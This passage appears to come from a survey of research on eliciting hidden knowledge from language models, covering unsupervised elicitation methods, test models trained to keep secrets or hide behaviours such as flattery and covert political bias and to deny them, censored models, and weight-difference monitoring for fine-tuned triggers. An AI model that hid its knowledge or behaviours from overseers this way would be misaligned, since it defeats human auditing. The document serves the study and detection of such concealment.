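Researchers have two main ways to get answers from a model on questions that people can't check. They can train on easier questions, which people can label, and hope that the model answers the hard ones truthfully. Or they can use no labels, as CCS does, and rely on the coherence of the model's judgments.

### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well easy-to-hard generalization works by the share of the supervision gap it recovers:

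gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Hase and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and without training. If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. On four question-answering datasets, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* uses the same idea to train a reward model, which learns from the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and then scores solutions to problems from the harder levels.

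Kordi, Nayak and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, sorted each dataset's questions into ten groups by difficulty, and trained a model on one group at a time. Training on the easiest group helped with the next few groups but much less with the harder half. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model.

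The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by human standards, which is what matters when people can't supply labels. Kordi and colleagues found that, on most datasets, human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. A question that people can't label may therefore be easy for the model, and if the model can't answer it either, there is no knowledge to elicit.

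A bigger worry is that the hard questions may differ in kind from the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most training methods improved performance on larger problems in the same format, such as plans with more steps. On the same kind of problem in a different format, training often had almost no effect or made performance worse.

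### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, has a model label a set of examples and then trains the model on those labels. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. If all the labels follow a single concept that the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, the model should be able to infer each one from the rest. The score of a set of labels is

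U = α · Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − contradictions

P is the probability the model gives to a label when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. α sets the weight of this term, and Wen and colleagues start with 50. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order.

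Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must get opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. Suppose the model gives the labels in each set the following probabilities:

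| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictory pairs | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −14 |

The last set is absurd but has the best score. Its labels are very easy to predict, and two contradictory pairs cost only four points. Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly:

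1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
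5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the search starts from the first row of the table and picks statement 2. Given the sensible labels on the two statements about code, the model gives "true" a higher probability than "false". That contradicts the label on statement 1, which is also "true", so the search compares the two consistent options for the pair and chooses "false, true", which raises the score from −241 to −21. Without step 3, the search might have rejected the correct new label because it contradicted an older, wrong one.

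Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chatbot replies to rank by helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca). A fourth task was to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained or prompted with labels from different sources, and of CCS probes for comparison.

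| Task | ICM labels | True labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

ICM came within about a point of true labels wherever these were available. Wen and colleagues describe its result on predicting an author's gender as eliciting a superhuman ability, because people guessed correctly only about 60% of the time. They also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with the company's own human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding.

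ICM can find only concepts that are prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", ICM did no better than guessing. The model could not have inferred this preference from the task.

The coherence of the labels matters as well as their accuracy. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted true labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the corrupted labels worked much worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on opinion surveys, where ICM's labels led by about eight points on two benchmarks. This helps elicitation if the most coherent set of labels is the true one, but as with CCS, labels that record what people believe could be just as coherent.

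Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that, within a broad class of methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy if the model supplying the probabilities is the closest available match to the source of the correct answers. But the theorem assumes that some true labels exist. The penalty in the bound grows as the number of labels falls, so with no labels the bound guarantees nothing. They offer only a conjecture about when coherence is enough by itself.

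### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, showed that much cheaper methods get most of the same benefit. A few-shot prompt contains some labelled examples before the question. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting fills it with the model's own earlier answers:

1. Ask the model to label a batch of examples without any demonstrations.
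2. Put eight of these examples and their labels, half true and half false, into a prompt, and use it to label a new batch.
3. Put up to 128 of the new labels into the final prompt.

When Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions after each round, the method closed 83% to 100% of the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correctly labelled ones. Even prompts with random labels closed 53% to 93% of it. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it is doing.

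Bootstrapping is also far faster than ICM, which recomputes the probability of every existing label whenever it considers a new one. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original results. In TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions relied on the true labels. It required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched, so if the model could identify one answer as false, the rule could determine the labels of the others. In the gender task, simply asking the model gave an accuracy of about 75%, compared with the 65% Wen and colleagues had reported, so there was less hidden ability to elicit. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000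 examples, true labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the unsupervised methods they tested gained less, and in most cases nothing.

In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the paper on ICM, one participant wrote that the method's value for eliciting latent knowledge depends on how it performs in harder cases, where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

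### Three challenges

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets with three difficulties that earlier tests mostly left out. Some contain features more prominent than truth, some have unbalanced training sets, and one includes questions with no knowable answer. The models tested were the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 without chat training, which had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning.

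| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt; random probe | Nothing |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | Hard examples with meaningless labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Hard examples with the model's own labels |
| CCS; top principal component | Contrast pairs made from hard examples |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled comparisons of two numbers |
| CCS plus easy-to-hard | Both of these, with the two losses added together |
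| Ensembles | Up to 256 random probes or principal components, combined |

Canavan and colleagues hoped that the last two methods would be more robust. In an ensemble, at least one component might track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. They weighted each component either by whether it agreed with the others or by its AUROC on the number comparisons. Under the second rule, a component with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. They also tested prompts and probes with true labels as upper limits.

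The comparison somewhat favored the unsupervised probes. Canavan and colleagues used true labels to choose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems and to give each unsupervised probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC.

**Features more prominent than truth.** In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor, much as the earlier experiments on CCS had included Alice's opinion. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and changing its tense changed most by less than two. Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalization made no appreciable difference to CCS or the principal component when the prompt mentioned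 the professor.

Another dataset consisted of political claims whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they were left-wing or right-wing. When the prompt asked whether a claim was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. For comments from news sites, the prompt asked which were sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

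Canavan and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods find whatever is most prominent in the model. A model with 8 billion parameters may also lack information about whether many of the political claims are true. Even then, a useful method should give uncertain answers rather than sort the claims by party.

**Unbalanced training sets.** In many safety applications, nearly all the examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a harmful program. When the training sets were 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sets, had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model after training only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 if half of the training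 examples were malicious.

The figure of 0.87 may partly reflect how Canavan and colleagues made the dataset. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious sequences. A probe could therefore have picked up differences in style or quality.

On GSM8K, CCS and the principal component did much worse when every training solution was correct than with balanced data, as expected from how normalization works. When every training solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, although normalization should do just as much harm there. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The all-correct case, where the methods did badly, is closer to real monitoring.

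**Questions without a knowable answer.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as whether the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

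G is the set of scores on GSM8K and P is the set of scores on politics. Var is the variance of a set and μ is its average. Relative confidence is 100% if half the GSM8K scores are 3, half are −3, and all the politics scores are 0. It is 50% if the politics scores are also split evenly between 3 and −3. It is 5% if a method only separates the two subjects, with averages of 3 and −3 and a variance of 1 in each.

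Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but relative confidence was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the study, gives two reasons: some unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and others treated value judgments as ordinary facts. Bootstrapping classified all the liberal answers as correct. The mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, since real datasets seldom combine such different subjects, but confident answers to unanswerable questions would be a problem in any dataset.

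No technique was reliable on all three challenges. The ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning but not toxicity. Combining CCS with easy labels did not solve the problem of unbalanced data. When nearly all the commands were safe, the combination scored below the easy-to-hard probe alone on the larger model, so the unsupervised part made the probe worse. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model, and these may behave differently.

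### Failures that nobody notices

All these experiments used true labels to detect that the methods had failed. In practice, developers would use the methods because they have no such labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method sorts cases by something other than legality, its answers may still look confident and consistent, and nobody notices the failure until it causes harm.

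When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code for ICM on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A researcher would have needed true labels to know when to stop at the peak. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a similar collapse in reinforcement learning, where a model was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. Performance improved at first, but the majority answers became less accurate as the model learned from its own errors, and performance eventually fell sharply.

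The obvious checks offer limited protection. Several methods may agree because they all make the same mistake, as nearly all of them did on the political claims. Developers could also plant violations and see whether a method finds them. But people can plant only the kinds of violations they understand, as with staged thefts in the SmartVault, so a human simulator could pass the test. Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods on labelled datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but warn that real tasks may pose other difficulties nobody has thought of.

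### Telling the model how good the oversight is

A different approach is to train on flawed feedback but tell the model about the flaws. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes adding a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, so that the model can learn how the rewarded answer depends on who is judging it. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator, better than any used in training, and hope that the model will use its latent knowledge to answer as that evaluator would want.

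Harris and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from four partisan perspectives, with the perspective described in each prompt. They then asked it for articles that an unbiased evaluator would approve. Another model judged 64.8% of the pairs of articles even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the descriptions and 49.4% with the descriptions shuffled. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused requests more often. The method thus undid slightly less than half of the loss in even-handedness caused by the biased training data.

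In the other experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for accepting it. The prompt included a description of how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale that corresponds to s. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used 0. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% without the descriptions to 73.8% with them, but the model learned to use them in only six of nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

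This is weak evidence for the main argument. Whenever s was below 1, as it was in half of the training range, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it. Training therefore directly rewarded the model for being honest with strict evaluators, and the test only extended that pattern. Harris and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking performance at s = 0.25, within the range they had supposedly held out. On questions nobody can label, developers could not reward honesty in this way or run that check.

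Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the description of the evaluator may be wrong and that the model may not take an imaginary evaluator seriously. They reply that describing how feedback falls short is easier than giving perfect feedback, and that a model has some incentive to believe the descriptions because they help it predict its reward. The first reply works for known faults such as political bias or suggestibility, but not for mistakes that the developers are unaware of, like accepting a fake diamond in the SmartVault, because no training prompt would mention them. A model told that its evaluator is perfect might then give the answer that the best evaluator in its training would have accepted.

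## Test models whose hidden knowledge is known in advance

To score an elicitation method, researchers need to know the right answers and be sure that the model has them even when it answers wrongly. An ordinary model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, which leaves nothing to elicit. Researchers therefore train or choose test models whose concealed knowledge they already know.

Researchers usually make a test model by fine-tuning an existing model on examples in which it uses some piece of information or follows some habit. They often add examples in which it denies having the information or habit when asked. They then check that the model still acts on what it denies, because a model that had only learned to say "I don't know" would have no hidden knowledge to find.

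### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues call their Alice and Bob models quirky. They made 96, one for each pairing of an existing model with a dataset. Bob's errors are systematic and resemble mistakes a person might make. Bob labels a city the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, and labels a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

The researchers also ran a harder experiment than moving probes from Alice's prompts to Bob's. They trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured a sum's difficulty by the smaller of its two numbers, with larger values counting as harder. This experiment is closer to the SmartVault problem.

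As Hase and colleagues did with accuracy, Mallen and colleagues report the share of a gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, so it shows how well someone would do by relying on the untruthful output. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's prompts, where the model is truthful.

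On the hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 = 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 75%, because they calculated it from unrounded scores. When the training and test questions were equally difficult, the same method recovered 89% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.89, for an AUROC of about 0.85. Both percentages are shares of a gap in AUROC, not accuracies.

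The measure becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close together. For the questions about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe with a good AUROC of 0.85 would recover −100% of the gap. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs over all the datasets before calculating the ratio. Individual results still varied widely. On the datasets where Alice's and Bob's answers clearly differ, the share of the gap recovered by the best method ranged from 49% for subtraction to 92% for the sentiment of reviews.

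The choice of layer also mattered. In later layers, some probes trained on Alice's prompts followed Bob's errors instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues avoided most of these failures by choosing the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of its best improvement over chance on the kind of data it was trained on. This rule requires no labels for Bob's prompts, so developers could also use it when they don't know where a model is untruthful.

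CCS and the top principal component each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Training on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, lowered this to 15% for CCS and 36% for the principal component, even though hard questions are the main reason for using an unsupervised method.

The study's third headline figure, an AUROC of 0.95, is for mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector records a probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the scores for a new question differ from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's, but it does not give the right answer to either. It may also be detecting the name in the prompt. The best detectors scored between 0.75 and 0.90 on three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, and were nearly perfect on most of the others. The false answers therefore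 seem to account for much of the result, and the name for some of it.

EleutherAI later used the quirky models to test VINC-S, a method that combines four requirements for a truth direction. Scores along the direction should vary widely between statements, stay the same when a statement is paraphrased, reverse when it is negated, and separate a set of labelled true and false statements. Each requirement becomes a matrix A, and the method finds the direction w of length 1 that maximises

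wᵀ(α·A_variance + β·A_paraphrase + γ·A_negation + σ·A_labels)w

The weights α, β, γ and σ set the importance of each requirement. Like Schouten and Bloem's method, VINC-S has an exact solution.

With the best weights, VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for the top principal component. This small advantage is probably overstated, because the best weights were picked from the same results. The negation requirement, which was the original motivation for CCS, made the probes worse on average. The variance requirement helped, although the team had suspected it would be useless because it has no basis in logic. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

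### Models that keep a secret

A quirky model gives wrong answers but isn't trained to deny what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it.

| Family | Secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | It gives hints in a guessing game |
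| Secret Side Constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences | It follows the instruction without mentioning it |
| User Gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It gives advice suited to that gender |

The training data never state the word or the user's gender, so the model has to infer them from the examples. To check that the gender models had inferred the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues asked them questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on that gender. The models did about as well as the original model when its prompt stated the gender.

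A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with or without help from an elicitation technique. Black-box techniques use only the test model's input and output text. White-box techniques also use its activations, for example by converting middle-layer activations directly into likely next words or by breaking activations down with a sparse autoencoder.

The black-box techniques worked better than the white-box ones. The best of them write the beginning of the model's reply for it, or have it continue the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. With these, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender, although a random guess about gender is right half the time. Almost no technique worked on the Taboo models when they were asked directly for the secret word.

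Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box results were weaker because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without first computing it, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. On ordinary requests, where the model must use the secret to answer well, activations improved the guesses considerably. Activations from the original models, before they were trained on the secrets, barely helped, so the useful information came from that training.

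### Concealment that the researchers did not plant

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) used existing Chinese models, whose developers train them to avoid or misrepresent political subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, often made false statements about these subjects but occasionally answered correctly, so they must have had at least some of the information.

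The team started with 960 questions on twelve subjects and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. They used 10 to choose settings and 90 for testing. To make an answer key, they had an uncensored model answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared in at least three answers, and had another model verify them. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

The three kinds of technique that worked best were having the model continue a plain text outside the usual chat format, putting unrelated questions with truthful answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model to be honest in general. Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller model together revealed 26% of the facts, and ten answers after honesty training revealed 73%. None of the training data dealt with the censored subjects, so the model must already have known these facts.

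Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked well on the planted secrets but made the Qwen3 models less honest than using no technique. A ranking of techniques based on planted secrets may therefore not apply to other kinds of concealment.

Some of the successful techniques may work just by disrupting the censorship. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations made answers more honest even when they were unrelated to truthfulness, and so did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples. The two best black-box techniques also worked on three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1.

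These models conceal facts in conversation, but their false answers were easy to detect, often just by wording the question differently. When the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged whether it was true nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes did almost as well on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. The researchers trained the probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, on unrelated facts paired with honest and dishonest instructions.

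The answer key is less certain than one for planted secrets. A model that never mentions a fact may be hiding it or may never have learned it, so how much of the remaining 27% is latent knowledge is unknown. Casademunt and colleagues also preferred questions that produced both true and false answers over questions that the models always refused.

### Hidden behaviours and an investigating agent

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide facts about their own behaviour. The benchmark has 14 behaviours, including flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team used two methods to implant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, then two methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

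One way to implant a behaviour is to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it. The other is to train it on 40,000 invented documents, such as evaluation reports in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 shows the behaviour, and then have the model play PRISM-4. Before the models were trained not to confess, they often admitted their behaviour when asked, which suggests that they had information about it as well as a tendency to act on it. The weaker form of training against confession uses only replies that reveal nothing, while the stronger form also penalises the original confessions.

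The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. It chats with a test model, uses any extra tool it has, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after writing 25,000 tokens. Another model decides whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of test model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which uses an auxiliary model to write many varied text openings for the target model to continue outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write these openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce useful evidence that the investigator fails to collect or understand.

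Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the target had been trained. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points, however the behaviour had been implanted. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups have the same 14 behaviours. A benchmark with only one kind of training could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about white-box tools.

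### MechELK and the use of the correct answer

A test model helps only if the method under test has no access to the answer key. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, report an average accuracy of 84.7% for a method that fails this condition. It has three steps for each question:

1. Locate: add each possible answer to the question and look for components of the activation that are stronger with the correct answer than with the wrong ones. Choose the layer where copying in the activation from the correct answer most increases the probability of that answer.
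2. Verify: move the activation slightly in both directions along each component, and keep the components that make the correct answer more probable.
3. Elicit: combine the remaining components, add them to the activation, and take the answer that the model now finds most probable.

If y* is the correct answer and v is the direction of a component, the score in the second step is

[P(y* | activation + εv) − P(y* | activation − εv)] / 2ε

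where ε is a small number. A component passes if its score is above 0.15.

Every step uses y*, the correct answer to the question being tested, so the method cannot be used on questions nobody can answer. It finds a change that pushes the model towards y*, makes that change, and counts how often the model then gives y*. This might succeed even if the model did not know which answer was right. An obvious control would be to replace y* with a wrong answer and see whether the method "elicits" that just as often, but Park and colleagues report no such test.

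The three test sets contain 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, 1,200 questions for quirky models, and 400 scenarios involving deceptive behaviour. The first set provides no evidence that a model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one. Random error is a smaller concern, since an accuracy of 80% on 400 scenarios has a margin of error of about four points either way.

The reported averages also don't match the individual accuracies. Across all nine combinations of model and test set, the accuracies average 83.1% for MechELK and 73.6% for CCS, a difference of 9.5 points. Park and colleagues report an average of 84.7% for MechELK and a difference of 6.2 points. The 84.7% figure is therefore not evidence that MechELK can recover hidden knowledge.

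### Whether planted knowledge is stored differently

Most test models learn their secret through brief fine-tuning on a narrow subject. A model that learned to conceal something during long and varied training might store it differently. A tool could therefore work well on test models for reasons that don't apply to the models people worry about.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave unrelated web text to 33 test models and to the same models before fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". An investigating agent with this information identified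 the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think a model trained on a single theme can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

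Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft of their study. They had trained the Taboo models without any unrelated conversations, and white-box techniques looked unrealistically effective. In the final version, they used ten times as many unrelated examples as examples involving the secret, and the techniques looked much less effective.

One reply is that researchers can make better test models. Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly weakened the traces. But it also made the models, especially one of the small Llama models, learn the planted facts less fully.

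Planting information in a model can also disturb the representation of truth that a probe is supposed to read. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained versions of Qwen3-14B on documents about four of the AuditBench behaviours. After the usual procedure, the models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being a real person, up from 1%. A truth probe had rated real things 30 points more likely to exist than invented ones, but afterwards the difference was only about 10 points.

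They call their remedy grafting. They train the model on the documents before any chat training, calculate how the weights changed, and add that change to the finished chat model. The chance for Harry Potter then rose only to 25%, and the probe kept a difference of about 19 points. But on Llama 3.3 70B, grafted models showed the intended behaviour much less strongly until they had further training.

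Damaged test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 test models with three harmless quirks. Converting activations into likely words revealed the quirk more often in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that the damage hid the quirks, since the models also differed in how they were trained. But it does make a tool's failure on an easy planted secret weaker evidence that the tool would fail on a harder one, because the tool may have failed only because fine-tuning had damaged the model.

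Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model is still knowledgeable, converses normally and reasons in the same style as the original. They also suggest averaging its weights with the original model's, which weakens the planted behaviour but repairs some of the damage from training. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to make these models. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it made the models less natural in some of their tests. Minder and colleagues instead recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible, though they mostly tested general web text rather than conversations.

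Sheshadri and colleagues suggest testing tools on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which of these models most resemble future ones. This guards against conclusions that depend on a single training method, but all their models still come from narrow fine-tuning.

The objection applies less to quirky models because much of what they know, such as how to add, comes from their original training. The researchers planted only the rule for when to give wrong answers. But Mallen and colleagues point out that each model had to learn only two characters' answers to one kind of question. A model that can imitate thousands of people could not keep every person's beliefs available in every activation.

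The censored Qwen3 models are the strongest evidence against the objection. Probes trained on unrelated facts could detect their false answers, although nobody had planted those answers for the experiment. But the developers had deliberately trained the models to censor particular subjects. Nobody intends to train a human simulator, so success with censored models is weaker evidence that probes would work on one.

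## Decomposing weights to find what training put there

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone who has both the fine-tuned model and the base model it started from can subtract one from the other:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

The weight difference, ΔW, is a layer's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If the layer receives the activation a, fine-tuning has changed its output by ΔW·a. Researchers can calculate ΔW without knowing what the training data contained, which is useful because developers often publish a model's weights but keep its data private. However, ΔW is hard to interpret because a matrix that turns one vector of 4,096 numbers into another has nearly 17 million entries, and a model has many such matrices.

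### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest. Take a weight difference with only two rows and two columns:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output for input (1, −1) | Output for input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | (4, −2) | (2, −4) | (6, 6) | (2, −2) |
| First component | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (6, 6) | (0, 0) |
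| Second component | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Each component responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. The first turns (1, −1) into a vector six times as long that points along (1, 1). The second turns (1, 1) into a vector only twice as long that points along (1, −1). These factors, 6 and 2, are the singular values. The general formula is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

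where each σ is a singular value, each v an input direction and each u an output direction. The directions have length 1. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

The rank of a matrix is the number of components with a singular value above zero, here two. Stable rank also takes their strength into account:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank in the example is (36 + 4) / 36, or about 1.11, so the matrix behaves almost as if it had a single component. If both singular values were equal, it would be 2.

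Weight differences often have a low stable rank. LoRA guarantees a low rank because it builds each weight difference by multiplying two thin matrices. Gradient descent can also keep the stable rank low, even when fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A step on one example changes a layer's matrix by g·aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the layer and g depends on the error. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that if every step uses the same a, the changes add up to (g₁ + g₂ + …)·aᵀ, which has rank one however many steps there were. Real training data produce many different activations, but a trigger phrase repeated in hundreds of examples may come close to this case.

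### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a fine-tuned model for inputs that activate whatever the fine-tuning added. It uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the activation, one in the attention step and one in the small neural network after it.

1. Compute the weight difference for each matrix and keep the output directions of its 20 strongest components, which gives 40 directions per layer.
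2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For every token, calculate the cosine similarity between its activation and each direction, a·u / |a|, and record the lowest and highest values seen for that direction.
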